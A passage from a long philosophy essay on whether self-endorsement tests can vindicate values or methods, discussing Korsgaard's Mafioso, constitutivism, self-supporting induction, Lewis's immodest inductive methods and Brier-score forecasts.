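An idealizing subjectivist might doubt that she can use Parfit's defence. It best suits people who think that a theory of rationality can be true whether or not anyone believes it, although Parfit thinks that it also works if theories can only be better or worse justified. He concedes that if J. L. Mackie is right that we invent morality, we can plausibly insist that an acceptable morality should not be unrealistically demanding, whereas on several other views we can only hope so. Someone who believes that our attitudes create value could similarly insist on values that people are glad to have. That is reasonable to want, but it does not show that P got the selfish woman's values wrong, since she may know exactly what she values and wish that she valued something else.

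### Coherent eccentrics

The monk, the trader and the soldier would all be respectable people to become, but philosophers have also imagined agents who have appalling values and make no mistakes by their own standards. Allan Gibbard described an ideally coherent anorexic who would rather starve to death than have a figure plump enough to sustain life. In another of his examples, which *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster 2017) discusses at length, Caligula judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. He is coherent, imaginative and fully informed, and he still holds this judgement after scrutinizing it in light of everything else he values.

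Gibbard denies that this Caligula has any reason to torture people, however wholeheartedly he favours it. On Gibbard's theory, someone who calls an act rational expresses acceptance of norms that permit it. We can apply our own norms to Caligula, or to the anorexic, even if neither of them accepts those norms.

The philosopher Sharon Street holds instead that a judgement about reasons is true if it withstands scrutiny from the judge's own evaluative standpoint, given the non-evaluative facts. She therefore has to accept that an ideally coherent Caligula would be right about his reasons. She adds that such a person, accurately imagined, would seem "more like an interesting visitor from another planet than a human being".

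Hopster, who builds on Street's theory, thinks this consequence is less damaging than it looks. The historical Caligula had a reputation for killing on a whim and was probably nothing like ideally coherent, so he may well have been mistaken by the standard of his own values. Hopster also cites experiments in which people were confident that moral judgements bind members of their own culture, but became more relativist when considering increasingly foreign people and, finally, aliens. He suggests that it may not be part of common sense that a truly alien Caligula is making a mistake, though he acknowledges that nobody had yet tested people's opinions of ideally coherent eccentrics.

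The self-ratification test cannot settle this disagreement, because Gibbard and Street agree about how things look from Caligula's own standpoint. Gibbard condemns him by norms that Caligula does not share. If Caligula is also glad of the process that produced him, and would have chosen it over any other, that process passes the test at top ranking. Street's remark about other planets may offer some comfort, since perhaps no sensible course of reflection leads from ordinary human attitudes to values like Caligula's. But in that case the starting point and the standards of sensible reflection exclude him, and his approval of himself plays no part.

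An example from Parfit shows the kind of problem the test can detect. A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Street considers two versions of the case. In one, his indifference ends at midnight on Monday, so he schedules an agonizing operation for Tuesday to avoid a lesser pain later in the week, then tries to cancel it when Tuesday comes. He might approve on Monday of a procedure that left him with these values, but no longer approve of it on Tuesday.

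In the other version he remains indifferent even on Tuesdays, so he has no such conflict with himself. Street argues that he also seems less irrational once we imagine him vividly, because he feels detached from his Tuesday pains, as a Buddhist monk might. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, objects that a man this detached hardly suffers on Tuesdays, so he has not shown that he is indifferent to suffering. To test whether he is, the post proposes a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, his captors will, if necessary, deceive him on the day into thinking it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he is sane but was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, the post concludes, he is as irrational as he ever seemed.

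That conclusion is convincing, at least as a report of how the choice strikes most people. But a man who would choose the Tuesday whichever day he was asked could approve of himself throughout. Self-ratification can rule out someone who will disagree with himself by Tuesday, but not someone whose odd preferences never change.

### Favouring a procedure and deferring to it

A defender of the test could reply that Carlsmith's argument uses the wrong kind of endorsement. The monk favours the monastery as a means, scoring it highly because it is good at producing monks. But the test was supposed to identify which procedure he accepts as an authority, meaning one whose results settle what is valuable for him. Someone can favour a procedure as a means without accepting it as an authority.

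Parfit describes a case that illustrates the difference. You and I share a desert island. You have a bomb that could destroy it, and you have made yourself someone who always carries out threats, so I have to work as your slave. I could free myself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats, and Parfit supposes that to do this I must make myself believe that ignoring them is always rational. I do so, and it works. One day you forget that I have changed and threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. I refuse, and you set off the bomb.

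It was rational for me to acquire the belief, but acting on it was still irrational. Parfit concludes that having good reason to make yourself believe something does not show that the belief is correct. I could have been very grateful to a hypnotist who gave me my belief about threats, but I had no reason to treat him as an expert on rationality. The selfish woman among the lie detectors is in the opposite position, since she may accept P as an authority on what she values but wish she had never gone near it.

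The objection defeats the simpler version of Carlsmith's third step, in which the woman is only glad that somebody is pursuing Y. It also suggests a harder test. People who accept a court's authority accept its ruling even when they lose. The monk can likewise ask himself what he thinks of a case in which the monastery had taught him to love money. If he accepts its authority, he should say that money would then have been valuable for him, but he is more likely to say that something would have gone badly wrong at the monastery. He has to answer from his present point of view, because if he had actually learned to love money there, he would presumably have approved of that too, and the test would be as easy as before.

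Many people who are happy with how they turned out would fail this harder test. To pass, a person would need to believe that whatever the procedure produces is valuable for the person who goes through it, but would not need better values. People can acquire this belief the same way they acquire their other attitudes. The monks might teach that their rule reveals each man's true calling, and the traders might say the same of the market. Each graduate would then accept his own course as an authority, and the undecided man would be no closer to a choice.

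Carlsmith's wording, that P implies that pursuing Y is the thing to do, seems to allow for this. A person who is sure of Y but can't say what makes it right for her will find it convenient to believe that P has authority.

The convenience of the belief is no evidence that it is correct, as an argument adapted from Parfit shows. He considers people who think that promise-keeping is rational because, according to the self-interest theory, they should believe that it is. If the theory is true, their belief is false, because it conflicts with the theory. If the theory is false, its implication that they should hold the belief does not support the belief. The same reasoning applies to graduates of P who accept its authority. If P lacks authority, their belief gains no support from the fact that P produced it. If P has authority, they are right, but we would need some other reason to think so before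 we could rely on them. Distinguishing means from authority therefore improves the test, but passing it is still not a reason to defer.

### Endorsement on independent grounds

Perhaps the test should ignore any approval that comes from Y. On this version, P independently ratifies itself for s if a person with the attitudes P(s) would endorse P using only attitudes that P did not give her. This requirement is coherent and would stop the monk from citing his devotion in favour of the monastery, but its usefulness depends on what attitudes he has left.

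He might use the values he had before he arrived and has kept. Suppose the undecided man already hates being lied to, and would still hate it after a year in any of these places. If the trading firm recruits people with false promises, he can hold this against it even after he has come to love trading. His judgement would be independent of his new values and keep some connection with his old ones, which is what Carlsmith found missing.

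P itself strongly influences which attitudes survive. If the trading firm had also removed his hatred of lying, he would have no objection left. The more completely a procedure changes someone, the fewer independent attitudes they have left to criticize it with. After a total change they would have none, so any such procedure would pass a test that requires only non-rejection and fail one that requires approval, regardless of what it had done to them.

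The test could prevent this by counting all of his original attitudes, including those that P removed. But by the end he no longer holds all of them, so only his earlier self can apply them. That amounts to choosing a procedure by his actual attitudes, which may conflict or include foolish opinions about how to reflect.

Hopster's discussion of a former member of the Ku Klux Klan suggests a more generous way of counting a person's original attitudes. The man now despises his earlier racism. On Hopster's view, he can call it a mistake if his earlier standpoint already gave him reason to detest it, even though he had not noticed. By the same reasoning, a graduate could appeal to anything that followed from her original attitudes, as well as to what she consciously thought. However, Hopster determines what followed from them by asking what she would judge if she were coherent, imaginative and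 informed about the facts, and someone would have to choose that idealization procedure.

Another possibility is to use attitudes that the graduates of all the rival procedures share. The monk, the trader and the soldier may agree that people should know the facts before they commit themselves. But this preference is no longer unanimous if one of Carlsmith's contentedly deceived people is included among the graduates, and the test provides no reason to leave him out. The preference also would not rule out Carlsmith's egoist novel, which contains no falsehoods.

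If the test excludes every attitude that some procedure could have changed, the judge starts to resemble Hutcheson's observer, who has no feelings about anyone and is indifferent between kindness and malice. The attitudes a person can usefully judge by are mostly ones he already has. The undecided man doesn't need to consult a future trader about the firm's false promises, because he already hates being lied to.

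## Does full reflection rule out immoral values?

Korsgaard believes that nobody can reflect without valuing their own humanity, and that anyone who thinks this through will end up valuing other people's humanity too. If she is right, no procedure could have instilled the value people place on their own humanity, so a graduate who judged her course by that value would not be repeating what the course had taught her. Reflection would also lead everyone to some form of morality when it goes far enough. Carlsmith's claim that almost any values could pass the self-ratification test would then apply only to people who stop reflecting early.

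### From needing reasons to valuing humanity

Korsgaard begins with what it is like to make a decision. A person who notices a desire can step back from it and ask whether to act on it. The strength of the desire doesn't answer that question, so she needs a reason. A fact outside her doesn't settle it either, because she can ask what gives that fact its authority, and then ask the same about whatever she points to next.

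Kant described the problem in terms of freedom. A free will must follow some law, since it would otherwise choose for no reason, but it can't take the law from anything outside itself and remain free. His solution was the categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will as laws. Korsgaard distinguishes this from the moral law, which permits only principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together in a workable system. An egoist also has a law, though it covers only her own interests, and so does someone who treats every passing desire as a reason. So far, reflection requires a person to have a law but doesn't determine which one.

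A person's actual laws come from what Korsgaard calls practical identities. A practical identity is a description of yourself that you value and that makes your life and actions seem worthwhile to you. Most people have a jumble of them, such as being someone's friend, a member of a religion or a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist has a reason to keep her patients' secrets because she sees herself as a psychiatrist, and she has an obligation to keep them when betraying them would mean she was no longer one. Korsgaard finds this idea in the ordinary remark "I couldn't live with myself if I did that". If breaking a law would destroy an identity so important to someone that she would rather die than lose it, her obligation is unconditional.

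Korsgaard admits that at this stage "moral obligation is not yet on the table", because people have valued themselves under very different descriptions. Where honour was what mattered, a man's identity was his reputation in a small social world. To get from this variety to morality, she argues roughly as follows:

1. A reflective being cannot act without treating something as a reason.
2. Her reasons come from her practical identities.
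3. She could give up any one of these identities, but without any she would have no reasons and could not act.
4. She needs such identities because she is human, a reflective animal. So if it matters to her that she lives up to them, it must matter to her what human beings like her do.
5. Whatever else she values, then, she values her own humanity.

She illustrates the fourth step with people who argue that life is meaningless without ties to a particular community. Someone who says this is claiming that human beings need such ties and that it matters whether they get what they need, so he is no longer speaking only as a member of his own community.

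The fourth step is also the one many critics reject. In *The Sources and Stances of Moral Normativity*, Bagnoli (2021) describes the objection that something can be a condition of valuing without being valuable itself. For example, regretting a mistake requires having made one, but that doesn't make mistakes valuable. Korsgaard has since said that her argument doesn't need the general principle that the condition of all value must be valuable. In her newer version, she claims only that people express a value they place on themselves whenever they treat what is good for them as worth pursuing.

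The newer version is easier to accept. Someone who gives up her weekends to learn the cello seems to treat herself as a person whose projects are worth the trouble. But this version also requires less, and many wicked people think well enough of themselves to meet it.

### Other people's reasons

Korsgaard agrees that I can consistently value my own humanity without valuing yours. If my humanity makes my desires reasons for me, I must admit that yours makes your desires reasons for you, but we could both accept this and remain enemies. She adds that even if consistency did require me to respect you, I would owe that respect to myself, and morality is supposed to include things I owe to you.

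Korsgaard therefore tries to show that reasons were never private. She models her argument on Wittgenstein's case against a private language, one that nobody else could possibly understand. To mean something by a word, I must be able to use it wrongly. If the only test of whether a sensation counts as "S" is that I feel like calling it "S", I can't go wrong, so I haven't meant anything. She thinks reasons work similarly. When I give myself a reason, I lay down a law that I might fail to follow, and it must be possible for me to bind someone else in the same way.

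She finds evidence in everyday life. If I call your name in the street, you can keep walking, but you will feel that you are ignoring me and probably that you owe me an excuse. A student who knocks on a teacher's door and a teacher who is about to go home will work out together when to meet. In her main example, you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would feel if you were the victim. You see that you would resent it and think your tormentor ought to stop. You would think so simply because you are a person, and the stranger is a person too, so by the same reasoning you ought to stop.

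Korsgaard's comparison with language shows less than she needs. I can understand why my opponent wants to take my queen without having any reason to let her. Korsgaard considers an egoist who says that her examples show only how easily people give in to pressure from one another. She answers that anyone who hears the stranger's question as speech, and not as noise, has already acknowledged that both he and the stranger are someone. But the tormentor could acknowledge this and still think that such treatment would be outrageous in his own case because of his rank. Korsgaard imagines a man who says that being tormented would be terrible for him because he is himself. She claims that the argument never really fails in this way.

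### The Mafioso

In a commentary published with Korsgaard's lectures, the philosopher G. A. Cohen described a Mafioso whose immoral values do seem to survive reflection. The Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour. He has thought about the code and endorses it, and he feels bound by it even when he would rather do something else. If he is tempted to spare a man the code requires him to kill, he resists, because sparing him would betray who he is. He is more of a problem for Korsgaard than Hume's sensible knave, who cheats to get richer. The Mafioso will make sacrifices for his principles, and his practical identity gives him obligations in the same way she says everyone's does.

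Warmbier (2021), in *Refleksja jako źródło autorytetu*, reports that Cohen and other critics concluded that Korsgaard's reflective endorsement is purely formal, so a mafia boss can go through it as well as anybody else.

In her published reply, which Velleman (2020) quotes at length in *Self to Self*, Korsgaard grants that the Mafioso's obligations to be ruthless are real "not just psychologically but normatively". They are real in the sense that people are bound by the laws they make for themselves until they make others, and his endorsement gives these obligations their force. She says it would be tidier to hold that only obligations consistent with morality are real, so that he merely feels obliged, but she rejects this as an easy way out.

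Korsgaard argues that if the Mafioso kept reflecting, and asked why it matters that he be strong and honour-bound even when he is tempted not to be, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. If the rest of her argument works, this commits him to valuing humanity in general, and so to giving up his life in the Mafia.

The concession was probably unavoidable. If his endorsement created obligations only when he endorsed something moral, the obligations would come from morality and his endorsement would add nothing. Korsgaard wanted to explain the authority of morality by endorsement, so she has to accept that an immoral person's endorsement creates obligations too. But then his code survives all the reflection that comes before the steps from valuing himself to valuing everyone, and only those steps can rule it out.

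Even if a Mafioso discovered through reflection that he valued humanity, it isn't clear that he would have to obey the moral law. In a note to the lectures, Korsgaard says that accepting the laws of morality doesn't abolish a person's other laws, and that morality doesn't always override them. She doesn't explain how to settle the conflicts. The Mafioso might therefore have two sets of obligations, and would need some further reason to put the moral ones first.

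In *History, morality, and the test of reflection* (1996), Bernard Williams, another of the lectures' commentators, separates the question of whether morality can survive reflection from the question of what justifies its claims on us. He says that the two coincide only if we grant further assumptions. The Mafioso's case suggests that Williams was right to be careful, since the Mafioso's code survives a good deal of reflection, but few people would say that this justifies its claims on him.

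### Real reasons to commit murder

Cohen also doubted that anyone can be bound by a law of his own making, since he could always repeal it. He wrote that "there's not much 'must' in a 'must' that you can readily get rid of". Korsgaard answered that a person needs a reason to change a principle. She argued that someone who changed his principles with every new impulse would have no mind to change, only a series of impulses.

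Velleman points out that reasons are easy to come by on Korsgaard's account, because anyone who can adopt a principle at will can also adopt another that gives him a reason to drop the first. He thinks that, on her view, people's psychology restrains them. For Korsgaard, a reason normally consists of an impulse and a principle that endorses it, and people can't choose their impulses on the spot. They can change them only by gradually changing their practical identities.

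This makes a person's obligations more stable, but it also makes a Mafioso harder to reform. He wants to kill anyone who threatens the organization, and his principles endorse that impulse. In *A Law of One's Own*, O'Shea argues more generally that Korsgaard can't adequately justify the critical resources people use to navigate their practical identities, and that self-legislation therefore becomes arbitrary. For example, if the Mafioso may change his code whenever he likes, it hardly binds him, but if he needs a reason to change it, most of his reasons will come from the code.

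Velleman concludes that Korsgaard's Mafioso has genuine reasons to commit murder. In Kant's theory, a killer has to will a general principle of killing each time he kills, which he can't do without contradiction. On Velleman's reading of Korsgaard, the Mafioso adopted his principle years ago and doesn't need to will it again, so he faces no such contradiction when he kills. His humanity gives him reasons not to be the sort of man who has reasons to murder, so he is irrational, though the killing may still be rational for him.

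Velleman calls this position concessive Kantianism and finds it attractive. Kant was committed to the claims that people who do wrong are irrational and that their reasons always weigh against what they do. Velleman keeps only the first claim. He applies it to Williams's example of a husband who treats his wife badly and sincerely doesn't care. Perhaps nothing the man wants gives him a reason to be nicer. But Velleman suspects that he does have some reason to stay married, and that he is treating his wife in a way that would suit only a stranger or an enemy. His projects conflict, which makes it hard for him to cope with the reasons he has, as every agent must. He probably created this conflict himself over many years, and it is up to him to resolve it.

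Velleman doesn't claim that Korsgaard would add up her commitments in the same way, and it is more than she seems to want. It also may not be enough to condemn the Mafioso's values. The unhappy husband could end his conflict by becoming kinder or by leaving. Likewise, a Mafioso who is torn between his code and a concern for humanity could resolve the conflict by suppressing the concern, unless Korsgaard is right that he can't. A Mafioso who has no such concern isn't torn, and his projects may fit together better than most people's.

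### Has he reflected properly?

Perhaps Cohen's man hasn't finished reflecting. Mitchell-Yellin (2016), in *Deep Reflection*, defends Korsgaard as an orthodox Kantian who holds that immorality is always irrational. He argues that Cohen and Velleman both overlook how inadequate reflection explains immoral actions. He thinks Cohen overstates the difference between Korsgaard and Kant over the source of moral norms, and that Velleman mixes his own view of agency with hers.

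This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the mere existence of thoughtful gangsters as a refutation. The Mafioso has asked what his code requires and whether he is willing to live by it, but he may never have asked why living by any code matters. Few people ask that, so his failure to notice a contradiction is weak evidence that there isn't one.

It is hard to define adequate reflection without referring to the values it should lead to. Suppose it means continuing to ask what one's values depend on. When the Mafioso asks why he should be strong, he might say that weak men are contemptible and he couldn't stand to be one. If he asks why it matters what he can stand, he may eventually answer that this is his life and he is the one who has to live it. That is a way of valuing himself, as Korsgaard predicts, but it doesn't mention anyone else. Someone could insist that he hasn't reflected adequately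 until he values everyone's humanity. But then adequate reflection would rule out his values by definition, and he could reasonably ask why he should want to reflect adequately.

Carla Bagnoli's *The Mafioso Case* (2009) gives a fuller account of what immoralists lack. She argues that the proper form of practical reflection requires relating to others as having equal standing. Immoralists can't do this, so they aren't fully autonomous. She doesn't think that reason can force them to be moral by showing that they are incoherent. In her view, reason shows its authority when it presents them with a change that it would make sense for them to make.

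Such a change isn't hard to imagine. A man who cares about honour wants respect, but most of the people who defer to the Mafioso are afraid of him, and he despises their opinions anyway. If he began to treat them as equals, their respect would be worth having. He could see the appeal of this before he had changed, which is an advantage over the self-ratification test, where a person gives his verdict only after the procedure has changed him.

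But the mafioso denies outsiders equal standing. He may grant it to other men of honour, explain himself to them and care what they think of him. If proper reflection has to include everyone else, Bagnoli has built the disputed value into her account of reflection. Her appeal to changes that make sense avoids this problem, but a change towards immoral values can also make sense to someone, as joining the Mafia might make good sense to a lonely young man with no prospects.

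Bagnoli has since criticized Korsgaard's reliance on endorsement, arguing that endorsing an impulse gives it authority in a person's deliberation but doesn't filter out immoral impulses. Bagnoli also separates what makes an action wrong from what gives a person a reason to avoid it. A murderer may damage his own integrity, and that may give him a reason not to kill, but the murder is wrong mainly because of what it does to the victim. So even proof that the Mafioso was undermining himself would not explain what was wrong with his conduct. She quotes a related remark by Harry Frankfurt, "Our response to sinners is not the same as our response to fools." Frankfurt thinks that people define themselves by what they can't help caring about, whether or not it is moral.

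### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's later work relies more heavily on constitutivism, which tries to derive norms from what it is to be an agent, meaning someone who acts rather than someone to whom things merely happen. Some standards do seem to come with being a certain kind of thing. A house is for shelter, so a house that lets in the rain is a bad house. As Bagnoli explains the position, rational norms, including moral obligations, serve to make a single self out of a bundle of impulses. People can break these norms now and then, though doing so makes them less unified, but someone who disregarded them completely would no longer be an agent.

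If this is right, the Mafioso is defective as an agent in the way a leaky house is defective as a house. This standard would apply to him whatever he cares about, because he acts and so has to constitute himself as an agent.

McDonald (2010), in *Agency and Responsibility*, argues that Korsgaard's account of agency is too restrictive to make sense of immoral agency, and so can't properly account for responsibility. If a murderer falls short of full agency because he murders, it is harder to say that the murder was fully his own act, and he may seem less responsible for it than he is.

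Enoch objects in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) that the Mafioso might not mind being defective. Suppose the Mafioso accepts that being an agent requires aiming to constitute oneself in the way Korsgaard describes. He can reply that he must be a shmagent, someone who is very like an agent but lacks that aim. He will go on planning and giving orders as before, and he can ask why he should prefer to be an agent. Similarly, trying to checkmate your opponent is part of playing chess, and someone who moves the pieces without that aim isn't really playing. But that gives him no reason to try for checkmate unless he has some reason to play chess.

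Constitutivists can reply that agency, unlike chess, is unavoidable. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already doing what agents do. Velleman makes a similar argument in reply to other critics, who said that his theory explains how reasons influence people but not why they have authority. He believes that agents have a drive to understand themselves, which leads them to do what makes sense to them given who they think they are. A person can't stand back from this drive and treat it as a foreign influence, because regarding it as an influence at all is already an attempt to understand himself.

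Velleman adds that people come to accept a norm in favour of doing what makes sense, because accepting it helps them understand something they were already doing. He says the process thereby "affirms itself". This self-ratification is more impressive than a monk's approval of his monastery, because nobody could have decided how to live without trying to make any sense of himself, while the monk could have joined a trading firm.

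If an aim really is inescapable, the shmagent's question loses most of its force. One objection is that being unable to escape an aim doesn't give us a reason to pursue it, just as a prisoner whose guards make him play chess all day may still have no reason to win. But the prisoner has a life outside the game, from which he can decide that winning is pointless, and nobody has a comparable position outside agency. This is Hutcheson's argument about our evaluative standpoints again, and it seems about as good here as it was there.

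However, an aim has to be very thin to be inescapable, and the Mafioso already has the one Velleman describes. Velleman says that a man who is lazy and condemns laziness can't make complete sense of himself, but the Mafioso doesn't condemn what he does. When he kills a traitor, he can explain that he is a man of honour and the victim broke his word, which makes him easier to understand than most of us. To exclude him, a constitutivist has to add something to agency, such as respect for humanity in general or a willingness to treat everyone as an equal. The Mafioso can live and deliberate without either, so he has good reason to ask why he should want to be an agent in this richer sense.

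None of these arguments excludes the Mafioso without relying on the value it was meant to establish. Korsgaard's comes closest. She may well be right that he values himself, but to show that he must also value his victims, she has to assume that he hears the stranger's question as coming from someone who matters in the way he does.

Some men like him would hear it that way. Cohen's Mafioso is sometimes tempted to show mercy. If this is partly because he can imagine how his victim feels and is bothered by it, then he already cares a little about someone outside the code, and further reflection might lead him to side with that concern. If he is merely tired or squeamish, reflection probably won't lead him to side with mercy.

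## What do self-endorsement tests achieve in induction, probability and voting?

Carlsmith's claim that almost any procedure could pass the self-ratification test rests on guesses about what monks, traders and gangsters would approve of. Philosophers and economists have applied similar tests to rules for predicting, forecasting and voting, and can often work out exactly whether a rule passes. Forecasts nearly always pass while voting rules often fail, and comparing the two helps explain what makes such a test hard to pass.

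### Induction and counter-induction

Induction is reasoning from cases people have observed to cases they haven't. Hume objected that the obvious defence of induction, that it has worked so far, is circular, because anyone who expects it to keep working for that reason is already using induction.

The philosopher Max Black argued that an inductive rule could support itself. His rule says that if most A's examined so far have been B, the next A will probably be B. Most past uses of this rule have succeeded, so, by the same rule, its next use will probably succeed too. In *The Problem of Induction*, Wesley Salmon agrees with Black that the conclusion doesn't appear among the premises, but objects that the argument relies on the rule whose reliability it is meant to establish. Salmon calls this rule-circularity and shows that it can also support a fallacy, such as affirming the consequent (inferring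 "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q"). For example, if affirming the consequent is valid, then coal is black. Coal is black, so affirming the consequent is valid. Both premises are true, and the argument follows the rule it defends.

Salmon's more worrying example is counter-induction, which means expecting the opposite of what has usually happened. A counter-inductivist whose train has been late nine times out of ten expects it to be on time tomorrow. When told that most of her predictions have been wrong, she replies that her next one will therefore probably be right. She and the ordinary traveller each apply their own rule to the same facts and conclude that it is about to succeed.

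Self-support would not separate the two rules even if induction had mostly failed. The ordinary traveller would then have to expect induction to fail again. The counter-inductivist's rule would have mostly succeeded, so by that same rule she would have to expect it to fail next time. Whether the rules support themselves depends on past evidence, but in every case either both do or neither does, even though they always give opposite predictions.

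Salmon also imagines a crystal gazer who consults his ball about whether crystal gazing works and announces that it does. If a scientist objects to his record, he can ask why he may not use crystal gazing to judge crystal gazing, since she uses the scientific method to judge the scientific method. The gazer adds that he has seen in his ball that science will have a run of bad luck.

Black answered that a self-supporting argument counts only if we have no independent reason to reject the rule, and we do have such reasons to reject counter-induction. He didn't claim to have answered Hume. He thought people who already knew a rule to be fairly good could use it to discover that it was better or worse than they had supposed. Salmon doubted that Black had shown where this initial confidence comes from. He also asked what we should have said about counter-induction if nobody had noticed anything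 wrong with it.

The real difference between the rules is how accurate their estimates become in the long run, not what either implies about itself. In *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, Salmon (1957) considers sequences in which the proportion of some outcome approaches a limit. Suppose the proportion of heads from a bent coin approaches 0.7. Someone who always estimates the long-run proportion by the proportion so far will eventually get as close to 0.7 as she likes. A counter-inductivist who subtracts the observed proportion from 1 will end up near 0.3, and more tosses won't correct her estimate. A sequence might never approach a limit, so Salmon claims only that induction can predict successfully if any method can.

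This is a good reason to prefer induction, but it depends on the coin having a long-run proportion of heads regardless of what anyone believes. Idealizing subjectivists have no such fact to appeal to.

Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, thinks philosophers have been too critical of using induction to assess induction. People do it whenever they test a thermometer or ask whether a witness has been honest before. He separates these ordinary checks from what he calls self-certification. A thermometer's record supports trusting it now if you have some independent reason to think it has been accurate, but the record is worthless if you think so only because you trusted its readings. Lipton's explanation is that if the thermometer had been unreliable, an independent check would probably have revealed some errors, whereas someone who simply believed the readings would have noticed nothing.

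By the same test, the monk's gratitude is no evidence that the monastery understood him, because he would be just as grateful if it hadn't.

### Why trusting a method requires it to pass

Passing may still be necessary even if it proves little. David Lewis argued that passing is necessary in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method, in his sense, is a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly to believe things. People can use such a method to estimate almost anything, including how accurate inductive methods are. Lewis calls a method immodest if someone using it would estimate that no rival is more accurate.

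Lewis compares choosing a method to choosing among consumer magazines that rank one another. Their rankings can't help you pick a magazine unless you already know whose ranking to trust. Immodesty doesn't make a method worth trusting. Lewis tells a story about a crystal gazer, much like Salmon's, and remarks that "Immodesty is too easy to come by." But if you completely trust a method that leads you to estimate that another is more accurate, you ought to switch to the other, and switch again if that one also leads you to prefer a rival. You can settle only on an immodest method, so Lewis calls immodesty a necessary condition for stable trust. Choosing among immodest methods then requires other grounds.

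Adam Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, makes a related point about a magazine that rates itself the best consumer magazine every year. A reader complains that the editors are rigorous about toasters and cars but make an exception for themselves. Elga rejects the complaint. When the editors recommend a toaster, they present this as good advice, so they can't consistently say that a magazine with contrary recommendations gives better advice. Ranking themselves first therefore follows from their other recommendations and is not a separate achievement.

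The argument applies to fundamental methods, which are meant to cover every question, including which method to use, but not to rules of thumb. A cook who goes by smell can admit that a thermometer is better, because she can put her rule aside. Someone whose fundamental method recommends a different one has no further method to fall back on, and she gets two incompatible sets of advice from the method she trusts.

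Some plausible views fail this requirement. One is that you should give an equally well-informed friend's opinion as much weight as your own when she disagrees with you. Brian Weatherson points out that some of his friends accept this view and others don't, so the view requires those who hold it to become less confident of it. Elga concludes that views which always require some concession to a trusted adviser are refuted, because their advice is incoherent when the disagreement is about how to respond to disagreement. He thinks a partly conciliatory view avoids this problem, because people who hold it concede on many matters but not on how to respond to disagreement.

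The exemption can look like cheating, although if Elga is right about the magazine, every fundamental method needs something like it. It also shows how little a view may have to change to pass the test. Someone who adopts the partly conciliatory view will treat disagreements about medicine or restaurants exactly as she did before, so if her old view was wrong about how to handle those, the new one is too.

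### When every forecast passes

Probability makes it possible to calculate how easy the test is to pass. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. For a forecast of rain, the outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 therefore gets a penalty of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

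Suppose a person's credence, or degree of belief, that it will rain is p. She can work out the penalty she should expect from any forecast q:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right-hand side is the same for every forecast. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so she always expects her own credence to do best. The table gives the results for three people.

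| Penalty expected by someone whose credence is | from a forecast of 0.2 | from a forecast of 0.5 | from a forecast of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The woman with credence 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 from her own forecast and 0.25 from a forecast of 0.5. A man with credence 0.2 expects 0.16 from his own forecast and 0.41 from hers. Because they disagree about the weather, each thinks the other's forecast is worse. The undecided man's problem recurs here, since every credence from 0 to 1 passes the test even though each person has to rank her own above all the others.

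Everyone passes this test partly because of the choice of penalty. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square. The woman with credence 0.7 would then expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 from forecasting 0.7 but only 0.3 from forecasting 1, so she would do better to announce that rain was certain. Only people who were already certain one way or the other would rank their own credence first, though someone with credence 0.5 would be indifferent between all forecasts. Statisticians choose penalties like the Brier score because they make each person expect to do best by reporting her own credence, which leaves her no reason to misreport what she believes.

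The forecasts can be checked against the weather. If the woman and the man each repeat their forecast on a hundred days and it rains on seventy of them, her average penalty is 0.21 and his is 0.46, although each was entitled to expect to do better than the other.

### When only one method passes

Lewis found a case in which self-recommendation is far more selective. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied a family of inductive methods that differ in a single number, λ (lambda), which measures how cautiously someone learns from experience. Suppose you have drawn s marbles from a bag containing k colours, and s_i of them were red. Your credence that the next one will be red is

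(s_i + λ/k) / (s + λ)

You reason as if you had also seen λ imaginary marbles, divided equally among the colours. Suppose there are two colours and you draw one red marble. With λ = 2, your credence that the next will be red is 2/3. With λ = 100, it is about 0.505, and with λ = 0, you are certain.

Lewis asked which values of λ are immodest under Carnap's measure of accuracy, the squared error of estimates of population proportions. He argued that, given a complete description of a sample, exactly one value is immodest.

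The result is surprising because the Brier calculation also uses squared errors. But Carnap's measure averages a method's errors over all the samples of a given size that people could draw, not just the sample the judge has seen. Suppose a woman with λ = 2 draws 98 marbles from an enormous bag, 49 red and 49 green. She is now fairly sure the bag is evenly mixed. Someone who has drawn only one or two marbles would do well to keep their estimate close to one half, so she would recommend a much larger λ for general use, which is 100 by Lewis's formula. She needn't think her own opinion about the bag is mistaken, since she already has the evidence that makes a larger λ attractive.

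The only value that passes is sometimes a terrible one. If every marble in the sample is the same colour, that value is λ = 0. Someone using λ = 0 who has drawn a single red marble is certain that all the marbles are red, which works very well when they are all the same colour. Lewis thinks adopting this method would be plainly unreasonable. He keeps immodesty as a requirement and proposes looking at a wider range of methods or, preferably, finding a different measure of accuracy. He had also considered counting only samples that include the evidence already in hand, but he says λ = 0 would still be the only value to pass when there is no evidence.

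*Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, a reply published the following year, called his solution important if correct, and Lewis later returned to the subject. But even if the theorem is right, a test isn't good just because few candidates pass it. The only candidate that passes this one can be a person who is certain of everything after seeing one marble.

### Voting on how to vote

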